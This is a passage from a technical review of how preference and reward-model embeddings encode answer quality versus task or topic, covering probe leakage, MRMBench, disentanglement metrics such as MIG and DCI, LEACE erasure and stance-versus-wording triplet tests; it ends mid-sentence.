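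Version 1 did check for order effects. Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the two scores, which looked right. But adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so the check couldn't detect a constant bias towards the first reply. The same bias had produced a misleading training curve. Over five passes through the data, accuracy seemed to rise from 83.3% to 95.2% and then fall to 62.4%, and version 1 attributed the peak to the learning rate. When both orders were scored, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 65.3% with no peak, because the earlier peak had come from the bias growing and then disappearing.

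The linear probe on differences had a different problem, because version 1 split its rows at random between training and testing. Each pair supplied two rows, the difference $d$ labelled positive and its reverse $-d$ labelled negative. A linear probe without an intercept that has memorised the label of $d$ also labels $-d$ correctly, so much of the test set repeated the training set with the signs reversed.

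The single-reply probe leaked in the opposite direction, which pushed its score down to 21.75%. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply from the same pair was in the training set with the opposite label. The probe recognised features of the shared conversation and gave the test reply its partner's label, which was always wrong. If it was right half the time on the remaining 26%, it must have copied the partner's label in about 88% of the leaked cases. Version 1 presented the score as evidence that preference exists only in comparisons, but it is better evidence that the vectors identify the conversation. Assigning labels at random within pairs would have exposed both leaks, because the probe on differences would still have scored far above 50% and the single-reply probe far below.

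Version 2 kept the pairs together but introduced another error. It kept only the first 384 tokens of each text, but the two replies differ at the end. As a result, 649 of the 8,000 test pairs were identical, 615 because of the cut and 34 because their full texts were the same. The probe scored each of these pairs as zero, which the evaluation counted as a mistake. The vectors for the 615 pairs matched the layout grouped by question only because the inputs no longer contained the replies. The probe's accuracy was 56.5% on all pairs and 61.5% on the pairs that still differed. Version 3 keeps the end of each text and counts a tie as half correct.

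### What the corrected probes can read

The corrected accuracy of 61.5% beats the simple rules. Picking the longer reply is right in 51.8% of pairs, and a regression on length and the size of the vectors reaches 52.9%. These rules leave out other descriptive features, though. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that ten language models trained as reward models on the same dataset all had an AUROC below 0.74. Adding reply length, a refusal indicator, a toxicity score and the similarity between prompt and reply raised it to as much as 0.84, although each feature alone had only a weak effect. A stricter baseline for Kirin's probes would combine such features.

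Kirin's figures also allow a rough estimate of how strongly the conversation affects the probe's score. The single-reply probe labels 54.9% of individual replies correctly and ranks 60.8% of pairs correctly when the two replies' scores are compared. If the scores were normally distributed and independent within a pair, 54.9% accuracy on single replies should give about 57% on pairs. The observed 60.8% implies a correlation of about 0.6 between the scores of two replies to the same conversation. More than half of the variation in the score would then come from something the replies share, even though the probe was trained only on preference labels. Some of this is expected, because the averaged hidden states include part of the conversation.

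The first version had also claimed that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, with no separate value for each. A linear probe can't test this claim, because for any weights $w$

$$\langle w,\; h_A - h_B \rangle = \langle w, h_A \rangle - \langle w, h_B \rangle$$

The probe scores each reply separately and subtracts one score from the other, as the right side shows. Like any method that gives each reply a single score, it can't represent circular preferences. The two linear probes therefore differ only in how they were trained. On the same pairs, their accuracies differed by 0.7 percentage points (95% interval −0.2 to 1.7).

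Kirin then compared two small neural networks, which can differ in this respect. One scored each reply separately and was right on 64.9% of pairs. The other read both replies together and was right on 65.6%. The 0.7-point lead had an interval from 0.0 to 1.4, which left the question unresolved under a rule Kirin had fixed in advance. In repeat comparisons, the second network's lead was −0.3 points with the states from all four passes through the layers and 0.0 with another version of the model.

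These results come from one model family and one dataset with noisy labels. They show that a frozen model contains some preference information. Without its contrastive term, the fully trained reward model of Nath and colleagues ranked 68.2% of pairs from the same dataset correctly, so the probes' accuracy is low partly because the task is hard. Kirin didn't test other datasets, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probe's direction carries over between tasks.

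### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A held-out-task test needs several datasets that differ in what makes an answer good. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used six. Three have human ratings of news summaries or short stories, and three test common sense, for example by asking which ending fits a story.

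The researchers showed Llama 3.1 70B two texts and a question such as which is more coherent. They completed the prompt twice, once stating that the answer was Choice 1 and once that it was Choice 2. The probe's input was the difference between the two hidden states at the final token. The two prompts share most of their content, so the subtraction removes much of the topic. The supervised probes used human labels, while the unsupervised ones used only the direction in which the differences varied most.

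Maiya and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other five. Over the 30 combinations, the supervised probes averaged an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.73, and the unsupervised ones averaged 0.83. The lowest supervised score was 0.58, for a probe trained on a dataset about the order and causes of events and tested on one about summaries. The unsupervised probes scored almost the same on a given test dataset whichever dataset they were trained on. On story endings, for example, they scored 0.98 or 0.99.

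Most of the unsupervised probes pointed in similar directions, ignoring sign, with cosines above 0.7. The supervised probes had cosines close to zero, yet they still transferred to some extent. Whether a probe transfers depends on its inner product with the differences between good and bad answers on the new task, not on its similarity to the other probe. For example, if good answers are higher than bad ones by (1, 1) on both tasks, the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each rank both tasks' answers perfectly, even though they are at right angles. Transfer therefore has to be tested by applying one probe to the other's task, not by comparing their directions.

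This is good evidence for a shared direction, but the direction may represent agreement with a statement more than the quality of an answer. Every prompt contained both texts, the criterion and a claim about which text won. A model could use one direction for "this claim is correct" across all six datasets, whether the claim concerned coherence or the order of events. The probed vectors also differ from preference embeddings in that they describe a verdict on two texts rather than a single response. To test a reward model the same way, researchers would train a probe on its vectors for one kind of answer, such as maths, and then use the probe to rank another kind, such as medical answers.

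### Six preference dimensions

*Probing Preference Representations* applies probes to reward models directly. Its benchmark, MRMBench, has six tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The labels come from human ratings in two existing datasets, including HelpSteer. Each task has an easy version with two classes and a hard version with three. The researchers freeze each reward model, take the vector at the end of the answer and train a linear classifier on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examples. Each test set has about 1,000 examples.

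The paper concludes that reward models capture human preferences effectively. On the easy version, a baseline, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, averages 75.2%, and the best reward model, URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averages 80.6%. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the baselines had any preference training.) But the classes are unequal, and the individual scores suggest a different reading.

| Task | Largest class in training | RM-Gemma-2B | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B |
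|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 53.1% | 54.5% | 80.4% | 87.5% |
| Helpfulness | 58.2% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Correctness | 60.4% | 74.5% | 69.4% | 75.6% |
| Coherence | 68.2% | 72.5% | 67.0% | 72.6% |
| Complexity | 86.6% | 90.9% | 89.1% | 90.9% |
| Verbosity | 75.2% | 82.2% | 79.1% | 82.2% |

All six scores for RM-Gemma-2B, a small reward model, are within 0.2 points of those for another model built on a different base. The most likely explanation is that both classifiers always give the most common label. The test sets come from the original datasets' validation data, so their class proportions can differ from those in training. In the hard version, where the "helpful" class is unchanged, RM-Gemma-2B again scores 71.7% on helpfulness.

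If this is right, a constant guess averages about 74.4% on the easy version. The best reward model then beats that guess by 33 points on harmlessness, 3 on helpfulness and 1 on correctness, and hardly at all on the other three tasks. Accuracy is a crude measure when classes are unequal. A classifier that always gives the common label may still have some information about the rare one, which AUROC would show better.

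The large gain on harmlessness should also be compared with a prompt-only baseline. If some prompts lead to harmful answers much more often than others, a probe can predict harm partly from the topic. HelpSteer's ratings vary between prompts too. Two of its attributes, complexity and verbosity, are descriptive, so predicting them wouldn't show that the embeddings encode evaluation.

The paper's strongest argument for the benchmark is that its scores predict how useful a reward model is. The researchers trained ten reward models from two base models and five amounts of preference data, and used each to train a chatbot. On every dimension, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and the chatbot's win rate was above 0.8. But more data and a larger base model could improve both, so the correlation doesn't show that chatbot training relies on the information the probes detect.

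In another experiment, the researchers ignored rewards for answers whose vectors were far from the centres of all the labelled groups. The chatbot's win rate rose from 57.4% to 63.5% with two groups per dimension, typically one good and one bad. With a single group per dimension, which makes no distinction between good and bad, it still reached 63.0%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from ignoring rewards for unfamiliar answers, which doesn't require the distances to encode quality.

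### Probes before and after preference training

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of three chatbots with 3 to 4 billion parameters, before and after training them on preferences with each of six methods. For each version, they took 10,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, and trained linear probes on the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the best layer.

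| Training method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the methods change the models' internal representation of preference in different ways. KTO, which learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable, makes the preferred answers easiest to identify. DPO and ORPO make them harder to identify in two of the three models.

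The design resembles the leaky one in Kirin's first version. Each pair contributes both $d$ and $-d$, and the paper describes five-fold cross-validation without any grouping by pair. If rows were assigned to folds at random, about 80% of test rows had their mirror image in the training data. This may inflate the scores less than it did in Kirin's case, because a linear probe can memorise 1,000 examples more easily than 10,000 pairs. The inflation could also differ between methods if some make individual pairs easier to memorise, so their ranking is uncertain until someone repeats the test with pairs kept together.

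The methods also used different variants of UltraFeedback, and each was probed with pairs from its own variant, so some of the differences between methods may come from the datasets. The datasets can't explain all of them, because PPO and GRPO used the same variant and had very different results. The study includes no task probe, length baseline or held-out task.

Even if the probe accuracies are reliable, they don't track how well the chatbots answer. KTO raised the probe's accuracy on Llama by 11.4 points, while the model's average score on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, went from 6.33 to 6.31. ORPO lowered the same model's score to 2.12, but a probe could still pick the preferred answer in 78.6% of pairs. A model's processing can evidently separate good answers from bad ones even when the model doesn't produce good answers itself.

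### Recovering the prompt from the answer

A task probe usually picks from a list of tasks. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, built something more demanding, a decoder that reconstructs a prompt's embedding from an answer. They ran each answer through LLaMA-3-8B and a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses hidden states as a long list of features, and kept the 192 most active features. A linear map then predicted the hidden state that the same language model computes for the prompt. If $u_y$ holds the answer's features and $e_x$ is the prompt's embedding, the reconstruction error is

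$$s(x,y) = \lVert L u_y + b - e_x \rVert^2$$

and training chooses $L$ and $b$ to make it small. A low error means that the answer contains enough information to recover its prompt. The training set had 20,000 prompts with four answers each, written by different sources. What these answers have in common is mostly the prompt, so the decoder should learn to ignore differences in style.

Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 preference pairs, 100 each on helpfulness, maths and safety. They first had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each chosen answer to be longer or more flattering without changing its facts. The original had a lower error than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. When they compared the chosen answers with the rejected ones, the chosen answer had the lower error in only 48.7% of cases (53% for helpfulness, 47% for maths and 46% for safety).

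So an answer can contain clear information about its prompt that doesn't indicate whether people preferred it. In most pairs both answers address the prompt, and the bad maths answer with its algebra slip is as clearly about the maths problem as the good one. With 300 pairs, the uncertainty is about 6 points either way, so a weak relationship with preference remains possible. In the 70,000 pairs that Lu and colleagues later used for training, chosen answers tended to have slightly lower errors.

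The decoder is a task probe with a detailed output, not a preference embedding. It was trained to predict the prompt from an ordinary language model's features, without preference labels. The 48.7% result shows only that the decoder's prediction error doesn't rank answers by preference. The features may still encode answer quality, which a separate probe on them could test. To learn about a preference embedding, researchers would have to train both the decoder and a quality probe on a reward model's vectors.

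Lu and colleagues did use the error to train reward models. They added it to the Bradley-Terry loss with a weight $k$:

$$-\ln \sigma\Big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) + k\,\big[s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)\big]\Big)$$

This loss is lowest when $r = r^* - k s$, where $r^*$ is the reward that ordinary training would reach. The reward model has to lower its score for answers from which the prompt is hard to recover, so it must learn to estimate how well an answer matches its prompt.

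On RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs, a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. Its accuracy rose from 82.9% to 89.9% on reasoning and from 63.4% to 68.9% on difficult chat questions, but fell by between 1 and 2 points each on ordinary chat and safety. A 2-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, but RRM, an older method that adds artificial training pairs, reached 75.5%.

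Tests with rewritten answers suggest why the modified model improved. When an on-topic answer was paired with a long one that drifted off topic, the standard 9-billion-parameter model scored the on-topic answer higher in 50.0% of cases, and the modified model did so in 64.2%. On longer and shorter versions of the same answer, accuracy rose from 24.6% to 48.0%, close to the 50% expected if length had no effect. A signal that couldn't separate chosen from rejected answers still improved a reward model, apparently by making it less sensitive to style and more sensitive to the prompt.

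Matching the prompt can also conflict with quality. The best reply to a harmful request is often a refusal, which may contain less of the prompt than a dangerous answer does. Lu and colleagues therefore switched off the extra term for the roughly 7% of training pairs in which the chosen answer had a much higher error than the rejected one. They also warn that the error can favour answers that are on topic but factually wrong.

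## Disentanglement metrics

Disentanglement metrics go further than probes by scoring how neatly each factor maps onto the entries of the vector. They come from research on image models, where a program generates pictures from known factors such as an object's shape, position and colour. For a preference embedding, the factors would be task and quality.

### Scores for single entries

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced the mutual information gap (MIG). The mutual information $I(z_j; f_k)$ is the number of bits that entry $z_j$ reveals about factor $f_k$, and the entropy $H(f_k)$ is the number of bits needed to know the factor completely. For each factor, the metric takes the most informative entry, $z_{j(k)}$, and subtracts the information in the runner-up. It then divides by the entropy and averages over the $K$ factors:

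$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{H(f_k)}\Big( I(z_{j(k)}; f_k) - \max_{j \neq j(k)} I(z_j; f_k) \Big)$$

A MIG of 1 means that one entry fully determines each factor and no other entry reveals anything about it.

The DCI scores (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) start from a probe that predicts each factor from the whole vector. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, write $R_{jk}$ for the importance of entry $j$ in predicting factor $k$, scaled so that each factor's importances add up to 1. With a linear probe, $R_{jk}$ can be the size of a weight. For $L$ entries and $K$ factors, the scores are

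$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{jk}\log_K P_{jk}, \qquad C_k = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{L} R_{jk}\log_L R_{jk}, \qquad I_k = 1 - \text{prediction error for } f_k$$

where $P_{jk}$ is $R_{jk}$ divided by the total importance of entry $j$. Disentanglement is high if each entry matters for only one factor, and completeness is high if each factor depends on only one entry. Informativeness is simply the probe's performance. The overall $D$ weights each entry by its importance, while $C$ and $I$ are plain averages over the factors.

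These scores depend heavily on the probe. Eastwood and colleagues scored the raw pixels of robot-arm photographs and measured a disentanglement of 0.84 with random forests but 0.22 with small neural networks.

Averaging over factors can also hide differences between embeddings. Of the four layouts for the maths and medical answers, the one with separate directions has a MIG of 1. The other three each have a MIG of 0.5, because one factor has a gap of 1 and the other a gap of 0. The average doesn't show whether an embedding fails to encode quality, fails to encode the task, or has a quality direction that reverses between subjects. Researchers should therefore report the gaps for task and quality separately.

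### Rotating the code by 45 degrees

Let $t$ be 1 for maths and −1 for medicine, and let $v$ be 1 for good answers and −1 for bad ones, with all four combinations equally common. The code $(t, v)$ has one entry for each factor. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives

$$z_1 = \frac{t - v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{t + v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The entry $z_1$ is 0 for good maths answers and bad medical ones, so a value of 0 gives no information about either task or quality. This happens half the time, and any other value determines both factors. On average, $z_1$ therefore carries half a bit about each factor, as does $z_2$. Because the two entries tie on both factors, the MIG is 0.

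Linear probes still recover both factors exactly, as $t = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (z_2 - z_1)/\sqrt{2}$. All the weights have the same absolute value, so every importance is 0.5.

| Measure | Original code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Linear task probe | 100% | 100% |
| Linear quality probe | 100% | 100% |
| MIG | 1 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | 1 | 0 |
| DCI informativeness | 1 | 1 |

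Eastwood and colleagues ran a similar test with the seven factors behind the robot-arm photographs, mixing them evenly across all entries. In theory, this mixture should score 0 for disentanglement and completeness, and 1 for informativeness. With neural-network probes, they measured 0.13, 0.22 and 1.0 respectively.

If we rotate every embedding and the scoring head together, each inner product $\langle u, h \rangle$ stays the same, so the Bradley-Terry loss does too. InfoNCE with cosine similarity, the other loss used in preference training, is also unchanged. MIG and DCI disentanglement therefore measure whether an embedding's individual entries line up with the factors, which is narrower than whether the embedding encodes value. This alignment matters to someone who wants to interpret or edit single entries, but a reward model's head can use any direction in the embedding space.

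Eastwood and colleagues compared 30 image representations and found that disentanglement and completeness were only weakly related to how well linear probes did on new tasks. A score for how simple a probe can be while still reading the factors correlated at 0.96 with that performance.

### What training can recover

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unsupervised learning of disentangled representations is impossible without assumptions about both the models and the data. For example, if two independent factors follow the same normal distribution, rotating them produces a pair with exactly the same distribution, so unlabelled data can't show which pair is the original. In their experiments, it also seemed impossible to identify well-disentangled models without labels, and greater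 disentanglement didn't seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks.

Contrastive training has additional information, because someone has chosen which examples form positive pairs. Under strong assumptions, this is enough to recover the factors up to a rotation, a known result that follows from the density ratio behind InfoNCE. Suppose a unit vector $f$ of factors determines each example, and these vectors are spread uniformly over a sphere. Negatives are random examples, and an example with factors $f'$ is the anchor's positive with probability proportional to $e^{\kappa\langle f, f'\rangle}$. The best score is then $\kappa\langle f, f'\rangle$ plus a constant. An encoder that produces unit vectors and uses temperature $1/\kappa$ can match this score only if

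$$\langle z, z' \rangle = \langle f, f' \rangle$$

for every pair of examples. Only rotations and reflections preserve all these inner products. The encoder has recovered every factor, but its MIG could still be 0.

Preference data don't meet these assumptions, because quality comes in a few grades and the positives would have to resemble the anchor in both task and quality.

### Angles and shares of variance

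Some measures give the same result however the code is rotated. One is the angle between the subspace that represents the task and the subspace that represents quality. To find these subspaces, researchers can change one factor while holding the other fixed, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) does in its "vary-one analysis". Let the columns of $B_T$ and $B_Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. The singular values of $B_T^\top B_Q$ are the cosines of the principal angles $\theta_i$, and *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) averages their squares:

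$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i$$

Here $m$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical or one contains the other.

The angle between a quality direction and the task subspace should be compared with a baseline, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The average vectors of 100 tasks span up to 99 dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has an expected overlap of 99/4,096, or 0.024, with that subspace, which corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees. A quality direction at that angle is no better separated from the task than a random direction. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), which studies arithmetic in language models, builds its baseline from 1,000 random pairs of subspaces with the same dimensions as the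 measured ones.

Two perpendicular directions can still produce related scores. If the first entry of an embedding has a standard deviation of 10 and the second, independent of the first, has a standard deviation of 1, the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) give scores with a correlation of 0.98. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* reports that, in a real reward model, a preference direction learned from many users was nearly perpendicular to the model's scoring head, yet on both datasets it predicted held-out preferences better than the head did.

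Another measure is the share of variance that each factor explains. If every task has equal numbers of good and bad answers, the variance splits into a part due to task, a part due to quality differences common to all tasks, a part due to quality differences specific to each task, and a remainder due to variation among answers of the same quality in the same task.

| Layout | Task | Shared quality | Task-specific quality |
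|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped by question | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Grouped by quality | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Separate directions | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Separate directions, medical answers swapped | 96% | 0% | 4% |

These shares distinguish all four layouts and measure dominance and sharing separately, but they need many tasks. If the quality directions in $K$ tasks are mutually perpendicular and equally long, averaging them makes $1/K$ of the quality variance look shared, which is 50% with two tasks and 1% with a hundred.

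Information that accounts for a small share of the variation can still be easy to read. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) splits neural activity in a similar way. Most of the activity depended only on time, but linear readouts could extract all the measured task parameters along essentially perpendicular directions.

### Removing the task and testing for quality

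Concept erasure tests whether a quality probe still works after researchers remove linear information about the task. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier for the unwanted label, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. One round is often not enough, because other directions can contain some of the same information.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repetition with a formula. It rests on a proof that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, for any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average vector. The method therefore makes the class averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

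$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mu)$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the label, and $W^+$ undoes the rescaling. The vector $\mu$ is the overall average.

In the rotated code, LEACE removes the diagonal direction that separates maths from medicine, and a quality probe still scores 100%. With the medical answers swapped, the same erasure lowers a small neural network's accuracy from 100% to 50%, because how the second entry relates to quality now depends on the task. A fall in accuracy can therefore mean that the probe used task identity to interpret quality, rather than that it confused the two.

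Erasure works for a moderate number of subjects but not for thousands of prompts, because equalising the averages of $K$ classes can remove up to $K-1$ directions. HelpSteer2 has more than two training prompts for each dimension of a 4,096-dimensional vector, so erasing prompt identity could remove every direction.

Linear erasure also leaves nonlinear information behind. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to embeddings of face photographs for 85 pairs of attributes. On new photographs, linear classifiers for the erased attribute had average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55 across four encoders, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. Linear classifiers scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, but LEACE guarantees that result, so it doesn't show how well the erasure works on new data.

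*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) runs the reverse experiment on ordinary language models, erasing the direction for whether an answer is correct. A single learned projection lowered the AUROC of correctness detection from 0.77–0.94 to about 0.5 in all five models, while 32 rounds of INLP left it at 0.58–0.75. To separate quality from task, one would also need to measure how well a probe could still identify the task after the erasure.

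### When some tasks have mostly good answers

All these measures require labels for both factors, and most also assume that the factors vary independently. Suppose 90% of the maths answers are good but only 10% of the medical ones are. The code is still $(t, v)$, with a separate entry for each factor, but the task now predicts quality.

| Measure | Half good in each subject | 90% and 10% good |
|---|---|---|
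| MIG | 1 | 0.47 |
| Angle between the differences in averages | 90° | 13° |
| Variance explained by task alone | 50% | 82% |
| Variance explained by quality alone | 50% | 82% |

The average maths answer is now at (1, 0.8) and the average medical answer at (−1, −0.8), so the difference between them is mostly a mixture of task and quality. The two shares of variance add up to 164% because both include the part that task and quality have in common.

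Erasure does damage here too. To equalise the averages of the two subjects, LEACE has to lower the scores of maths answers relative to medical ones. He and colleagues derive how this affects a linear score. If good and bad answers within each subject differ by $\Delta$ standard deviations, and the share of good answers differs between subjects by $\beta$, the AUROC for good maths answers against bad medical ones becomes

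$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes normally distributed scores and unchanged accuracy within each subject. With $\beta = 0.8$, an AUROC of 0.92 falls to 0.61 for these comparisons, which make up 81% of all comparisons between a good and a bad answer. The overall AUROC falls to 0.67, although the score still separates good from bad equally well within each subject.

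He and colleagues observed such a loss in chest X-rays. They wanted embeddings that could be used to diagnose a collapsed lung but not to detect a chest tube, a common treatment for it. LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear diagnosis probe from 0.907 to 0.731, and 73% of the loss came from comparisons between patients with and without a tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, classifiers could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. He and colleagues prove that if an embedding keeps linear information about one of two associated labels, linear probes can detect the other label either overall or within at least one class of the first.

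They therefore erased the tube information separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung, which raised the diagnosis AUROC to 0.865. For preference embeddings, this would mean removing task information separately among good and bad answers. In the maths and medical example, this leaves the quality entry unchanged. But the method needs enough examples of every combination, and only 170 of the 19,237 X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung.

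A balanced dataset avoids the problem. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) crosses five tasks with three prompt formats so that neither predicts the other. Preference pairs are balanced by construction, but their labels can't be compared across prompts. Ratings can be compared, but they correlate with the prompt when some prompts get better answers than others, as in HelpSteer.

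### The nearest work on reward models

No reward-model study from 2025 or 2026 appears to use MIG or DCI to measure how well task is separated from quality, though researchers use these metrics in neighbouring fields. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies DCI to vectors that tell an agent which task it faces. Adding a contrastive loss could make the vectors more informative, while training them to be consistent over time improved disentanglement. The factors in that study are properties of the task and do not include quality.

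Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, come closest in reward modelling. They split a text's representation into one part that depends on a known bias and another that is independent of it, then train the reward model on the independent part. They prove that this part can be recovered up to an invertible transformation if the bias label has at least two values and affects the biased part strongly enough. Because an invertible transformation can mix dimensions, a representation that fully meets this guarantee could still have a MIG of 0.

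One experiment used shoe reviews in which the positive ones mentioned colour and the negative ones mentioned size. On test sets that weakened or reversed this link, the method's lowest accuracy was 60%, against 31% for an ordinary reward model. A model trained only on the biased part never fell below 53%. If that part had contained only colour and size, the model's accuracy should have fallen far below 50% when the link reversed, so the separation was probably incomplete.

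Another problem with using task identity as the bias label is that the method keeps only what is independent of the label. If some tasks had better answers than others, it would treat quality as part of the bias.

Researchers have also looked for separate directions within preference embeddings. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) finds many perpendicular preference directions, but principal component analysis always produces perpendicular directions, so this isn't evidence that the preferences are distinct. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) instead learns a low-rank projection of opinion embeddings from labels.

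Using labels to select features can also make groups look more separate than they are. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations for high-reward and low-reward reasoning. They measured clustering with the silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly separate ones. The score was 0.79 on a selected subset of the 16,384 features but only 0.005 on all of them. Much of the separation reflected whether the solution was complete. Length, a closed reasoning block and a boxed final answer alone distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.70. An autoencoder trained without the reward data had a silhouette score of 0.01 and no features that separated the groups.

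## Tests that set value against topic and wording

When some tasks have better answers than others, task and quality are hard to tell apart, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. Opinions have the same problem, because people who agree on an issue tend to raise the same topics in similar words. A vector that recorded only topic and wording would still put many of them close together. A conflict test separates value from topic and wording by using examples in which value favours one answer and topic or wording favours the other.

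### Votes from online deliberation

In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe ran such a test on text encoders, which developers train mainly to place texts with similar meanings close together. They wanted to know whether the distances between texts also show who agrees with whom, which matters for online deliberation platforms that group participants by opinion.

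The 11 datasets cover issues such as abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage. Across them, 1,462 participants wrote down their own views and then rated or voted on statements by others, 3,958 statements in all. Each test item is a triplet of a participant's own text $a$ (the anchor), a statement $p$ that the participant rated higher and a statement $n$ that the participant rated lower. The encoder is right if $a$ has a higher cosine similarity to $p$ than to $n$. Guessing would give 50%, and the best untrained encoder, sentence-T5-XL, averaged 65.2% over the datasets.

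So similarity does predict agreement, but there are two possible reasons. To separate them, Blair and colleagues assume that some subspace $S$ of the embedding holds the stance on a topic. Let $a_S$ be the part of $a$'s vector inside $S$ and $a_\perp$ the part perpendicular to it. For vectors of length 1, the difference between the two similarities, called the margin, splits into two terms:

$$\cos(a,p) - \cos(a,n) = \underbrace{\langle a_S,\; p_S - n_S\rangle}_{\Delta_S} + \underbrace{\langle a_\perp,\; p_\perp - n_\perp\rangle}_{\Delta_T}$$

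The preference part $\Delta_S$ is positive if $p$ is closer to the anchor in stance. The nuisance part $\Delta_T$ is positive if $p$ is closer in everything else, such as wording and style. Cosine similarity gives both parts a weight of 1. If both are usually positive in natural data, the encoder will usually be right even when $\Delta_S$ is tiny.

In the separate-directions layout, the two parts of the margin can have opposite signs. Let the good maths answer (5, 1) be the anchor, the good medical answer (−5, 1) be $p$ and the bad maths answer (5, −1) be $n$. After scaling to length 1, $\Delta_S$ is 0.08 and $\Delta_T$ is −1.92. The margin is negative, so the bad answer has the higher cosine similarity to the anchor, although comparing only the second entries would favour the good answer.

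### The same stance in new words

To create this kind of disagreement in text, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 875 real opinions in two ways. The preference match keeps the stance in different words, while the semantic distractor reverses the stance but keeps nearly all the words. The original opinion and its two rewrites form a hard triplet. In one example, the distractor turns "legal" into "illegal" and "no place in politics" into "a place in politics". Sentence-T5-XL gave the distractor a similarity of 0.87 to the original, against 0.82 for the match, which defends secular law in other words.

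The table gives the share of triplets that each encoder ranked correctly, before and after the training described below.

| Encoder | Natural, before | Hard, before | Natural, after | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% | 63.0% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% | 61.1% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% | 58.6% | 27.4% |

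On hard triplets, an encoder with no information about stance would choose by wording and pick the distractor almost every time, so it would score near zero rather than 50%. The 48.3% for sentence-T5-XL therefore means that stance outweighed wording in almost half of the triplets. In BGE-large, wording outweighed stance in nearly all of them.

Blair and colleagues conclude that the encoders' success on natural data comes almost entirely from the nuisance part. The hard triplets support a weaker claim, because they show only which part is larger when the difference in wording is extreme. In a sample of rewrites made with the same instructions, distractors had a word overlap of 0.70 with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, and matches had 0.12. Two natural statements rarely differ so much in how closely they follow a participant's wording, so a small preference part could still decide many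 natural triplets.

### Training on the conflict

Hard triplets can also serve as training data. Suppose a scorer gives the nuisance part an adjustable weight $\lambda$, where $\lambda = 1$ is ordinary cosine similarity. Its average Bradley-Terry loss is

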